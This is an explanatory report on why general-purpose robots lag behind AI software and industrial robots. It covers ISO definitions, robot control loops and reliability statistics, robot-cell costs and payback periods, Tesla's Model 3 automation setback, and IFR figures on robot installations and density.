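# Progress in general-purpose robots compared with software and industrial robots

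## What a general-purpose robot is and what the comparison measures

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, in places not built for it, without new engineering for each task. Almost no robots now in use meet this definition. A welding arm in a car factory, for example, may follow the same path along the same seam for years. A person in a warehouse might unload a van, clear a jammed conveyor and sweep the floor in one shift, without anyone rebuilding the warehouse between jobs. No robot on sale can take over that shift at about the cost of the person.

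The lag in general-purpose robots seems odd, because related technologies have come a long way. AI software now does computer work that takes skilled people days. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's association, counts five million industrial robots in the world's factories (IFR, 2026). Any judgement about how long the gap will last depends on exactly what one compares, and the everyday vocabulary of robotics makes that unclear.

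### Kinds of robot

The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2021) defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes". The robot can be fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform, and it is used for automation in an industrial environment. A manipulator is a jointed arm with its motors, and the axes are the separate directions in which it can slide or turn. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses the same wording for its statistics (IFR, *Industrial Robots*).

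ISO defines an industrial robot as multipurpose, but the definition covers only the arm, its controller and the means of programming it. The gripper or welding gun is a separate "end-effector". The arm, the end-effector, the supporting sensors and the task program together make up an "industrial robot system". The arm is therefore multipurpose in roughly the way an electric motor is, since someone has to build the rest of the machine for each purpose.

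ISO defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". Robot vacuum cleaners, milking robots and delivery robots are examples. Most service robots are as specialised as the welding arm, which is why IFR can sort them by application. A general-purpose robot would fit this scheme badly. IFR's *World Robotics* (2025) counts an arm on a self-driving base twice, the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot. IFR has only just started a separate survey of humanoids, beginning with data for 2025.

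ISO also requires a robot to have some autonomy, meaning that it performs its task from its own sensing "without human intervention". If a person steers an arm from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation, ISO classes the arm as a "robotic device". If an operator moved the arms in a film of a machine folding shirts, the film is mostly evidence of the operator's skill and the quality of the machine's hands, rather than of what the machine can do alone.

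ISO does not define "general-purpose robot", even in ISO (2025), the draft that will replace the 2021 vocabulary. The closest definition in the research literature describes software. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, defines a robotic foundation model as one that adapts to varied tasks, settings and robot bodies with little dedicated engineering or retraining. The limit on engineering matters most, because an ordinary industrial arm can also do many tasks if engineers have months to design fixtures around it. A general-purpose robot has to manage without that work. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, so a robot can be more general than a welding arm and still be far less general than a warehouse worker.

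The new draft does define a humanoid, as a "robot with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human", but this describes its body and not its range of tasks. Even the body can vary somewhat, since a planned ISO standard on training data for humanoids covers machines on wheels as well as on legs. The case for the human shape is that people have built homes, shops and factories around their own bodies, and IFR gives work in such places as the reason for making humanoids. But a human shape does not give a robot the skills to do useful work there. According to IFR's position paper, as reproduced in Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, humanoids have not yet mastered general-purpose use, and "dedicated purpose humanoids are much closer to deployment". A humanoid that carries the same crate between the same two shelves all day is a specialised robot, while a wheeled cart with two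 arms that could cook, load a washing machine and tidy an unfamiliar bedroom would be a general-purpose one. Sales of humanoids are therefore a poor measure of progress towards generality.

### How a robot acts

A robot works in a loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, software chooses a movement, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), is organised around this loop because every movement changes the scene on which the next decision depends. A robot that drops a glass can't undo the mistake as a writer can delete a bad sentence, and its task is now different.

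Some of a robot's sensors measure the robot itself, such as the encoders that measure the angle of each joint. Others measure its surroundings. These are mostly cameras, and sometimes force sensors in the wrist or touch sensors in the fingers. A camera image shows an object's shape and position but leaves its weight and friction uncertain, and the hand often hides the point of contact during a grasp. Depth cameras also measure transparent objects inaccurately. Gao and colleagues cite ClearGrasp, a program that corrects the depth image before the robot reaches for an object. It raised the success rate for picking up transparent objects with a two-finger gripper from 12% to 72%.

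Planning means breaking an instruction such as "empty the dishwasher" into steps and finding a path for the arm through each step. In many recent systems, a single neural network does much of both. A network trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements is called a vision-language-action model.

What comes out of planning is often a set of target angles for the joints. A controller converts these into torque, or turning force, with a rule that is quite simple in its basic form:

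torque = K × (target angle − actual angle) + B × (target speed − actual speed) + f

K is stiffness, B is damping, and f is an allowance for gravity, friction and other loads. The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target and a shock absorber were damping its motion. A high K makes the arm accurate, but it also makes the arm push hard against anything in the way. If the software estimates the tabletop to be a centimetre lower than it is, the hand presses into the wood. A low K makes contact gentler but lets the arm drift off target.

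In some systems, the gripper command has only two values, open and closed, as in *RAPID* (2026), a method for training humanoids to handle objects. The gripper can close without grasping anything. The width of its opening and the current in its motor are indirect signs of a grasp, but measuring contact at the fingers requires touch sensors.

These stages run at very different speeds. Contact forces can build up faster than a large model can respond, so the loop nearest the motors has to be the fastest. The humanoid in *RAPID* gets new joint targets 50 times a second and new torques 1,000 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American humanoid maker Figure AI, describes a system with three layers: a slow one that reasons about goals, one that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and one that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

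The robot chooses what to do next much less often. *WB-WAM* (2026) describes a model controlling a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The model predicts 32 steps of movement at once, and the robot carries out the first 20 at 20 steps a second before the model receives a new image, so a full second passes between images. Gao and colleagues calculate the age of the information behind a given step as the delay before the first step, plus the number of steps since then times the length of a step. For the twentieth step in *WB-WAM*, that is 0.95 seconds plus the computing delay. If somebody moves the glass in the meantime, the hand closes where the glass used to be. The fast inner loops can't correct this, because they only bring the joints to the target, and the target is wrong.

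Slow computing can directly lower a robot's success rate. The standard version of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, completed 71.3% of attempts across eight tasks. A version compressed to 8-bit numbers ran more slowly and completed 58.1%, while an even coarser 4-bit version completed 71.9%. The OpenVLA paper attributes the drop to the delay, and the 4-bit result supports this explanation because the coarser compression did not lower the success rate. Still, with 80 attempts per version, the 13-point gap could be partly luck.

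### Measuring the work

Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. An intervention is a moment when a person must step in because the robot has failed or stopped. Throughput is the number of units of work the robot finishes per hour. Uptime is the share of scheduled hours in which the robot is working.

Laboratories rely on the success rate, which can easily make a robot look better than it is. Success on individual steps can be much higher than success on the whole task, because the chances multiply. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time finishes all ten in about 60% of attempts. Retries also raise the rate, so 90% with retries is a weaker result than 90% at the first attempt, as Gao and colleagues point out.

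An employer would want to know how much labour a robot's failures require. If a robot sorts 200 parcels an hour and gets 99% of them right, it fails twice an hour, and if each failure needs a person, someone has to stay nearby. At 99.9% it fails once every five hours, and one attendant could look after many robots. The difference between those two figures looks small in a laboratory table, but it may decide whether the robot replaces any labour.

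Reliability is also very hard to measure with the usual number of trials. A robot that succeeds in 20 attempts out of 20 could, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as low as 83%. When no failures occur in *n* attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 flawless attempts to support a claim of 99%, and about 3,000 to support 99.9%. Many tests are far smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten attempts per task and warns that a score near 50% is uncertain by about 30 points either way; a hundred attempts reduce this to about ten points. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adds that the number of objects matters, rather than the number of attempts. A thousand attempts with the same five mugs amount to roughly five pieces of evidence about mugs in general.

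Long runs have a similar weakness when the record is incomplete. Gao and colleagues mention a robot, controlled by the model π*0.6, that made espresso for 13 hours, but note that duration alone does not establish uptime or how much human help the run needed.

### Three claims in one

Sceptics usually make a single forecast, that general-purpose robots are distant. IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) is typical in saying that mass adoption of humanoids as universal household helpers "may not happen in the near or medium term". IFR has a stake in the answer because its members include companies that sell today's robots, and its forecast dates from August 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. The forecast is also hard to test because "distant" covers at least three separate claims, each with its own evidence.

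1. Robots cannot yet do the work reliably. The test is varied work in unfamiliar places, at something like a person's pace, for weeks, with few interventions.
2. Robots cannot do it at near a worker's cost. The measure is the worker-equivalent hourly cost, or what a robot costs to do the work that one person does in an hour. A robot at half a person's speed needs two hours for each of the worker's, and the wages of whoever rescues it go on the bill.
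3. Manufacturers cannot build enough of them. Replacing the labour of millions of people would take robots on a similar scale, with motors, hands and batteries for each.

Any one of these obstacles would keep general-purpose robots rare, but they may be overcome at different speeds. A company can send better software to every robot it has sold within days, but building a gearbox factory takes longer. The results since September 2026 in which general language models controlled robots without robot-specific training mainly concern reliability, and the price of a robot hand has not changed.

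The kinds of evidence differ just as much in what they can show. Figure AI's film of Helix 02 shows a humanoid working in a kitchen, closing a drawer with its hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic. If the robot worked alone, a video like this shows that a humanoid can do these things at least once in that kitchen, but not how reliably it can do them.

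Laboratory tests measure reliability only under the conditions the testers chose. In simulated trials that Gao and colleagues cite, changing the camera's viewpoint cut one model's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Simulation can be a fair guide to real-world performance. Scores from SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the look of real test scenes, correlated at 0.92 with real-world success across six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) run on a Google robot. The correlation was 0.31 for a method that only checks predicted movements against recorded ones. SIMPLER's agreement with real-world results may not hold for other models or tasks.

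Workplace deployments are the best source of data on uptime and interventions, but companies choose what to publish. Engineering measurements show the limits a robot's body imposes regardless of its software, such as battery life. Theoretical arguments can explain why physical skill might lag behind software, but not when the lag will end. Cost estimates depend heavily on assumptions about a robot's working life and speed.

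Factory statistics record what companies bought. IFR collects them from nearly all suppliers of industrial robots and uses them to estimate how many machines are still in use. Some series go back to 1993. The statistics show how quickly robots have spread where they already pay for themselves, but not what a new kind of robot can do. Any forecast of how fast factories could produce general-purpose robots has to start from a record like this or explain why their production would grow differently.

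## How industrial robots work and what a robot cell costs

Most industrial robots replay a recorded movement. This works because engineers arrange everything around the arm so that the same movement succeeds every time. The arm, its gripper, the fixtures that hold the parts, the sensors, the fencing and the program together form a robot cell. The arm usually accounts for only about a third of the cell's cost, which explains much about where robots have spread.

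### Inside a cell

A robot cell might load a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A conveyor brings in rough metal blanks on a tray with a pocket for each one, so every blank sits within a fraction of a millimetre of a position the engineers chose in advance.

Before production starts, a technician teaches the arm its path by moving it to each important point and saving the joint angles. This produces a task program, which *World Robotics 2025*, IFR's statistical yearbook, describes as "a set of instructions for motion and auxiliary functions" (Müller, 2025). Here the instructions are roughly to go to the first pocket, close the gripper, wait for the lathe door to open, and go to the clamp.

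During production, the lathe sends a signal when it has finished a part. The arm reaches in with a gripper that has two sets of jaws, takes out the finished part with one set and puts in a new blank with the other. A pressure switch confirms that the lathe's clamp has closed on the blank, and the arm withdraws. If the switch sends no signal, the program stops and a warning light comes on to alert a worker. The robot does not diagnose the fault. A fence surrounds the cell, and opening its gate stops the arm, so the robot does not need to recognise people.

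In spot welding, clamps and locating pins hold the panels of a car body in place while a robot arm carries a welding gun to the first point. Two copper electrodes squeeze the panels together, and an electric current melts a small spot of metal between them. The arm then moves to the next point, and the points are in the same places on every car.

Engineers remove variation from the task in advance, so the arm does not have to perceive its surroundings or decide what to do. It needs repeatability, the ability to return to a taught position with very little scatter. IFR describes factory production as repetitive work that demands "millimeter-level precision at high speeds". Makers of ordinary six-axis arms generally quote a repeatability of a few hundredths of a millimetre, with the tool moving at a metre or two a second.

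Repeatability helps only if the part is also where it should be. Suppose a blank fits into the lathe's clamp with half a millimetre to spare. An arm that returns to within 0.05 mm of its taught position will load it every time. But if the tray lets the blank shift by a millimetre, even an arm ten times as precise would jam it against the clamp. Solving this takes a better tray, so companies spend the money on trays.

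A new task often needs new hardware as well as a new program. In the ISO definition, as Müller reads it, people can change an arm's motions without physically altering the arm, but adapting it to a different application involves physical alteration. For example, new software is enough to move a weld by a centimetre, but switching from loading shafts to loading gears also requires new jaws and trays, which someone has to test.

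At very high volumes, factories often use single-purpose machines instead of robots. IFR leaves most of these machines out of its statistics, including dedicated equipment for loading machine tools and for placing components on circuit boards. Industrial robots suit work that is regular enough to build a robot cell around but changes too often, or is too awkward, for a single-purpose machine.

IFR assumes that a conventional arm lasts 12 years when it estimates how many robots are in use, and a pilot study with major manufacturers in 2000 suggested that 15 might be closer. Müller expects the low-cost arms of recent years to last less than five. The equipment around an arm can become obsolete much sooner than the arm itself. For example, a fixture built for one car door is useless when the door's design changes.

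### The price of an arm

Two IFR totals imply an average price of about $30,800 per industrial robot. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* reports that the market value of industrial robot installations has reached $16.7 billion a year, and Müller counts 542,076 robots installed in 2024.

IFR did not give a year for the $16.7 billion, but it is very likely the 2024 total, because the yearbook's chapter on market value runs from 2019 to Müller's latest year, 2024. Being off by a year would hardly change the result. Dividing the $16.5 billion total in IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2025* by the 541,302 robots installed in 2023 gives about $30,500 per robot.

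The average is a rough estimate because IFR calculates prices for five large national markets and extrapolates from them to the world. Prices also differ by region. Companies in North America ordered 36,766 robots for $2.25 billion in 2025, according to *Robot Orders Grow 6.6% in 2025* by A3, the region's automation trade association. That is about $61,000 each, twice the world average.

One reason is that Asian buyers pay less. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, attributes this to the large number of competing sellers in Asia and the size of the orders there. The firm found that average revenue per robot worldwide fell 18%, from around $31,100 in 2018 to $25,600 in 2024, according to The Robot Report's *Global industrial robot market contracted 5.8% last year, reports Interact Analysis* (2025). IFR's figures are higher but imply a similar fall of 21%, from about $39,100 to $30,800.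 Some of this fall may not last, since Interact Analysis also found that many newer brands had given up profit to win market share.

### The price of everything around the arm

IFR's $16.7 billion leaves out most of the cost of a working cell. The 2018 total in IFR's *Robot Investment Reaches Record 16.5 Billion USD* covered "only the robots". IFR put the figure at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much, with software, peripheral equipment and engineering included. IFR's *World Robotics 2013* has the same ratio, with 2012 sales of $8.7 billion for robots and an estimated $26 billion for complete systems. Since the ratio was about three in both reports, six years apart, it looks more like an industry rule of thumb than a new measurement, but people who build cells give similar numbers. In LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a company guide for buyers, the arm is "rarely more than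 a third" of the cost. Under other budgeting rules, it is nearer a quarter.

The rest goes on grippers, fixtures, safety equipment, controls, and the labour of making them work together. A human hand can hold a screwdriver and then a sheet of glass, but a robot often needs a different tool for each. A tool changer, the coupling that lets an arm swap tools, can easily add around 30% to the arm's price, according to the trade publication RoboticsTomorrow (2016).

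Companies called system integrators do much of this work, buying arms from the makers and selling finished cells to factories. Small firms rarely have the engineering skills to do without them, and Müller calls the supply of integrators "quite often the bottleneck".

In 2018, $50 billion spread over 422,000 robots came to about $118,000 per cell, of which roughly $39,000 was the arm and $79,000 was everything else. Arms now cost $31,000, a fifth less. If the other costs have stayed at $79,000, a cell now costs about $110,000, only 7% less than in 2018. Those other costs would be more than two thirds of the total.

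### When a cell pays for itself

A company that buys a cell spends money now to save wages later. The payback period is the time until the savings cover the purchase:

payback in years = cell cost ÷ (wages saved per year − running cost per year − new parts per year × cost of each new part)

The last term covers the cost of changeover, since each new part needs its own jaws, trays, program and tests. The table applies the formula to a high-volume line and a small workshop, both using the $110,000 cell derived above. The other inputs are illustrative, with labour at $30 an hour and changeover at $6,000 per new part. The running cost includes maintenance and the time people spend looking after the cell.

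| | High-volume line | Small workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Cell cost | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Hours of labour replaced per year | 4,000 (two shifts) | 1,500 |
| Wages saved per year | $120,000 | $45,000 |
| Running cost per year | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| New parts per year | 1 | 4 |
| Changeover cost per year | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Net saving per year | $84,000 | $6,000 |
| Payback | 1.3 years | 18 years |

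The high-volume line recovers its cost in about 16 months. Even if the cell cost three times the North American arm price, or about $184,000, payback would take 2.2 years. The workshop would need 18 years, longer than the 12 years IFR assumes an arm will last, and if it introduced five new parts a year instead of four, the cell would never pay for itself.

A free arm would shorten the workshop's payback period only to 13 years, while halving the cost of changing over to each new part would shorten it to six. A firm that makes many things in small numbers therefore gains little from a cheaper arm and much more from a lower changeover cost.

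The same arithmetic shows why general-purpose robots are appealing. A general-purpose robot, by definition, needs no new engineering for each task, which removes the changeover cost and most of the cost of the cell. If such a robot cost $31,000 and could match the cell's speed with the same amount of supervision, the workshop would recover its money in about a year. Each of those conditions is hard to meet, but a robot that met them all could serve a very large market that ordinary industrial robots cannot reach.

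### Short runs, soft parts and final assembly

According to LANPDT's guide, suitable tasks have repetitive motion, parts that always arrive the same way, and measurable quality. Jobs that lack any one of these quickly become expensive. The guide says that asking for flexibility multiplies the fixtures, the programming and the time spent finding faults. It also advises buyers to train someone to own the cell, because cells without such a person "quietly go idle". That person's salary adds far more to the cost per robot in a workshop with one robot than in a large plant that can spread it over fifty.

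Flexible parts cause a different problem. A steel bracket has the same shape in the gripper as in the tray, so one taught path fits every bracket. A cable or a rubber seal changes shape when the gripper picks it up, and again when it touches something. No fixture can hold it in a known shape all the way to its destination. A robot following a taught path doesn't adjust for these changes, so it can push the seal into the wrong place.

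Final assembly, the stage at which a car gets its seats, wiring and trim, combines these difficulties. Each body shell differs slightly from the last, and many parts have to be pushed into place and adjusted by feel. RoboticsTomorrow reported in 2016 that few robot arms could do this because most came without force sensing. Consecutive cars may also have different options, which changes the sequence of tasks, whereas a person can handle all of this variation by hand.

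### Tesla's Model 3 line

Tesla, the American electric car maker, tested these limits at great expense. It planned a highly automated factory for the Model 3, its first mass-market car, and expected robots to do the final assembly. According to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*, the company assumed this would cut costs. Less than a year before problems with the plan became public, chief executive Elon Musk was presenting Tesla's skill with robots as an advantage over older car makers.

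Tesla was aiming for 5,000 cars a week in 2018 but at first could not make even half that number, according to *Tesla's problem*, a commentary from the business school IMD. In April Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and added "Humans are underrated". *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Musk was turning back to human workers after months of what the company called "production hell".

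Tesla was building thousands of cars of one model, so it could spread the cost of every fixture and program over many cars. But high volume also makes stoppages more expensive. At $35,000 a car, the lowest price Tesla had planned, a shortfall of 2,500 cars a week delays about $87 million of sales. Replacing a thousand assembly workers at $30 an hour would save roughly $1.2 million a week. Delayed sales are not lost profit, and automation caused only part of the delay. Still, a car maker in that position can't afford to spend many weeks debugging a robot to save on wages.

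Tesla's Model 3 production delay is weaker evidence about robots than people often claim. The explanation that Tesla relied too much on robots came from Musk himself, and Business Standard reported excessive use of robots as only one of the factors behind the delay. Some of the trouble was in transporting parts around the plant. HotHardware's *Tesla Blames Over-Reliance On Robots And Automation For Model 3 Production Delays* quotes Musk blaming a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts", which Tesla removed. Tesla published no failure rates for individual robots, so outsiders can't tell which tasks the robots failed at.

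Musk's admission is credible because it went against his interest, since he had so recently promoted the opposite view. It shows that in 2018 a rich and determined company, with a single product and huge volume, could not make final assembly regular enough for conventional automation in the time it had. It does not show whether robots that can see a misplaced part and correct for it would also have failed.

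### Cheaper cells in 2025 and 2026

Several developments now reduce the costs of a robot cell beyond the arm itself. The most established is the collaborative robot, or cobot, an industrial arm designed to work in the same space as people. A typical cobot limits the force it can exert and stops when it bumps into something, so a factory handling light, blunt parts may not need a fence. Technicians can often teach it a movement by pushing the arm through it. Müller notes that this kind of programming can remove the need for an integrator on simple tasks.

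Cobots made up 3.24% of industrial robots installed worldwide in 2018, by IFR's count, but they are now a significant part of the North American market. Companies there ordered 7,212 cobots for $241 million in 2025, according to the trade news site Rocking Robots. Cobots were 19.6% of all robots ordered and averaged about $33,000 each, compared with about $68,000 for the other robots.

Their customers are also moving beyond car plants. *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (O'Shei, 2026), a blog post that draws on A3's data, reports that North American orders for cobots rose 56% in the third quarter of 2026, to 1,831 of the 10,989 robots ordered. Cobots made up almost 44% of the robots ordered by life science companies in the first nine months of the year. O'Shei argues that cages and fixed tooling are impossible or too expensive in such places, and that products there change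 often. If that is right, the figures fit the payback arithmetic, since buyers with frequent changeovers are choosing the arms that need the least equipment built around them.

A basic cobot needs less fencing and takes less time to teach, but it still replays a path and does not detect where the part is. A cheaper arm may not save money, because one that costs a third as much and lasts a third as long costs the same per year of use.

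Machine vision can reduce the cost of fixtures. A camera photographs the part, software calculates how far it has shifted or turned from the position in which the technician taught the path, and the controller adjusts the whole path to match. A bin or a flat table can then replace a tray with machined pockets. *What are Integration Costs?*, published by Inbolt, which sells vision systems, makes this argument and adds that some suppliers can have a cobot working within a day. That is a seller's best case and probably applies to simple jobs. Adjusting a taught path this way works only for rigid parts, because a part that changes shape, such as a crumpled cable, needs a new path.

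AI models that write robot programs could lower the cost of each new part. A technician might describe the job in ordinary language and get a draft program, instead of teaching the robot every point by hand. In the workshop example, suppose programming and testing account for half of the $6,000 spent on each new part. If AI eliminated that half, the payback period would fall from 18 years to six, which is about the standard tax life of a robot in German mechanical engineering. The workshop would still have to pay for the cell itself and for machining jaws and trays.

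There is little evidence yet of savings on that scale. IFR includes natural-language commands among its trends for 2026, but only in general terms. In September, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* said easier programming and system integration were "reducing deployment costs", but gave no figure. A new estimate of what complete cells cost, comparable with the $50 billion for 2018, would show whether the savings are reaching buyers. In May 2026, IFR expected that wide adoption of AI in traditional industrial robots would take another five to ten years. Better software may well arrive sooner, but each factory will still need someone to build the gripper and test the result on its own parts.

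## What installation figures show about how fast industrial robots spread

The number of industrial robots in use has doubled roughly every eight years since 2004. Nearly all of the latest growth in sales came from China. In Japan, South Korea and Germany, companies now buy only about as many robots as they need to replace old ones. These figures describe conventional robot cells, so they are weaker evidence about how fast robots that need little engineering around them would spread.

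### Where the new robots went

The IFR estimates that five million industrial robots were in use at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. Popa (2026) reports in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* that factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, up 11% from the previous year and compared with 254,000 in 2015.

China accounted for 354,000 of the 603,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025, or 59%. Its installations rose by 59,000 from 2024, while the world total rose by about 61,000. Installations in the rest of the world barely grew, from 247,000 to about 249,000.

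Some of those other countries did buy more. Installations in the United States rose 12% to almost 38,500, passing Japan, where they fell 19% to 36,219. German installations fell 8% to fewer than 25,000, and the European Union as a whole was down 11%. Installations in India rose 15% to about 10,500, after averaging 27% growth a year since 2020. Brazil's rose 38%, mainly because car makers there more than tripled their purchases, which IFR thinks was likely due to investment by Chinese car companies. Brazil's market is only 4,300 robots, so a few new car plants can raise the national total sharply.

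### How IFR arrives at five million

Robot suppliers report their unit sales by country and industry to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which checks these reports against figures from national robotics associations. The IFR accepts shipment figures in place of installation figures, so a robot that spends a year in an integrator's workshop may enter the statistics a year early. If a reseller exports a robot without telling its maker, the IFR counts it in the wrong country. These errors have little effect on the world total.

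The stock of industrial robots is calculated, because no one counts the robots in factories. Japan's robot association reports its own figure. For every other country, IFR adds up installations over the past 12 years, the working life it assumes for a robot. Installations from 2014 to 2025 total roughly five million.

That total depends heavily on the assumed service life. UNECE, the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, and IFR estimated the stock at the end of 2004 as 848,000 robots if each lasted 12 years, or 1,120,000, about a third more, if each lasted 15. Müller expects low-cost arms to wear out early, which would make the true stock smaller than the published figure. If one in five robots installed since 2014 lasted only five years, today's stock would be about 4.6 million. If the share of short-lived robots is rising, the true stock is also growing more slowly than the published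 one.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A steady growth rate converts into a doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

| | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 2004–2025 | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| World stock | 2019–2024 | 11% | 6.6 years |
| World stock | 2025 | 9% | 8.0 years |
| China's stock | 2019–2024 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| World installations per year | 2015–2025 | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
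| World installations per year, IFR forecast | 2025–2029 | 7.5% | 9.6 years |

The 21-year rate is slightly too low because the 2004 figure for Japan included types of machines that other countries left out, and Japan had almost half the world's robots at the time.

Installations have also grown less steadily than the ten-year average suggests. Factories installed about 553,000 robots in 2022 and slightly fewer in each of the next two years. Installations then rose 11% in 2025.

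IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, based on economic conditions, technical progress and the opinions of leading robot makers, large users and national associations. Many of the people it consults sell robots, which could bias its forecasts upward, but its forecast a year ago of 575,000 for 2025 was 28,000 too low. One miss is little evidence of how accurate the method is.

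Even if the forecast is right, growth in the stock will slow. The calculation drops robots after 12 years, and factories bought far more robots in 2017 than in 2013. If installations rise smoothly to 806,000, the stock will reach about 6.8 million at the end of 2029, after growing about 6.5% that year. At that rate it would double in 11 years.

If a country installs the same number of robots every year and each lasts 12 years, its stock levels off at 12 times the annual figure. A country whose stock is below that level can still add to it without buying more robots each year.

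| | Installed in 2025 | Stock at end of 2024 | Level at the 2025 rate of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 2,027,000 | 4,250,000 |
| United States | 38,500 | 392,000 | 460,000 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 451,000 | 435,000 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 392,000 | 360,000 |
| Germany | 25,000 | 280,000 | 300,000 |

If annual sales stayed constant, China's stock would double, Germany's would grow by about 7%, and Japan's and South Korea's would shrink slightly. The combined stock of all countries outside China would reach about 3.0 million, only 13% more than at the end of 2024. One year's purchases can mislead, and IFR expects new car-industry investment to lift Korean demand in 2027 and 2028. But Korean installations have stayed near 31,000 a year since 2019, which suggests that most purchases there replace old robots.

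### Uneven adoption

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The world average for 2025 was 152, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur*, a Spanish trade report on IFR's figures. That is about one robot for every 66 workers. General Motors had put the first industrial robot to work in a New Jersey factory 64 years earlier.

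South Korea had 1,066 robots per 10,000 workers, or about one for every nine. Singapore had 873, Germany 469, Japan 452, the United States 323, China 193 and Mexico 64. If the world's stock kept growing at 9% a year and the number of factory workers stayed the same, the world average would reach South Korea's present density around 2048.

Much of the difference between countries comes from what they make. IFR's *One Million Robots Work in Car Industry Worldwide* reported that car makers had about a third of the world's robots at the time. Finland had 183 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2025, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), but its car industry had 1,288 per 10,000 in 2023, according to IFR's *Europe's Auto Industry Installed 23,000 New Robots* (2025). Electronics, cars, and metal and machinery accounted for 63% of the robots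 installed worldwide in 2024, and food makers for 4%.

Robot density has stopped rising even in some industries that suit robots very well. The German car industry had 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers in 2021 and 1,492 in 2023, or about one robot for every seven workers. Many of those workers do the kind of final assembly that Tesla failed to automate. Two years is a short period, though, and a rise in the number of car workers could hide some growth in robots.

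Newer markets are growing unsteadily from a small base. Popa reports that Chinese food and beverage companies installed 86% more robots in 2024 and then 37% fewer in 2025, and that installations in Chinese textile factories fell 92%.

Density is also much less reliable than it looks, because it depends on a country's count of its workers. The *Foreword* by Scheuter (2025) to IFR's yearbook put China's density at 567 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, the third-highest in the world. Seven months later, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put it at 166 for the same year and ranked China 22nd. The figure fell because IFR had switched to new employment data from China's statistics bureau. The two densities imply manufacturing workforces of about 36 million and 122 million.

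That revision explains almost all of the fall in the world average for 2024, from 177 to 132. It also reverses the ranking in IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022), because on the new basis China is still well behind the United States. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, probably also because of a new employment figure. If a drop in the number of robots had caused this, Korean companies would have had to scrap about 80,000 in one year, while installing about 30,000. Installations and stock are therefore a safer basis than density for claims about how fast robots are spreading.

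### China's growth and its causes

IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. The strategy partly aimed to build up domestic suppliers, whose share of the Chinese market rose from about 28% to 57% in a decade, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). Under its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, China is directing its AI research towards physical uses and counting on robots as a main source of economic growth. IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

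The figures do not show how much of the growth the strategy caused. China's electronics and car industries, the natural customers for robot arms, were expanding anyway, and the arms also cost less in Asia. In 2025 foreign suppliers' sales in China grew by 27% and Chinese suppliers' by 15%, so the boom that year did not depend on favoured local brands. Car makers bought 38% more robots, and metal and machinery companies bought 44% more. A government can encourage such purchases with subsidies and cheap credit, but more easily where companies are building new factories.

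### What economists have found about adoption

Falling prices may well drive adoption. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Fast-growing industries might buy more robots simply because they have money to spend. To reduce this problem, the economists looked at which industries had employed many people in 1980 on tasks that robots could later do. They estimated that robots raised annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, by about 0.36 percentage points. Robots also lowered the prices of the goods made with them.

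The price of a robot fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about 80% after adjusting for improvements in quality. Over roughly the same period, the number of robots per hour worked rose by about 150%, or 7% a year. Use grew steadily but did not surge, even though arms became much cheaper. This fits with the arm making up only about a third of the cost of a robot cell.

A shortage of workers may matter as much as price. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries adopted more robots where the number of older workers rose relative to middle-aged workers, who do most of the manual work in factories. A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 0.9 more robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014, when the average increase was about three. Ageing accounted for more than a third of the differences in robot adoption between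 countries. The link is probably more than a coincidence, because a country's age structure depends largely on past birth rates, which robots cannot have caused. Still, robot purchases in Japan and South Korea have not grown since 2019, although both countries have continued to age.

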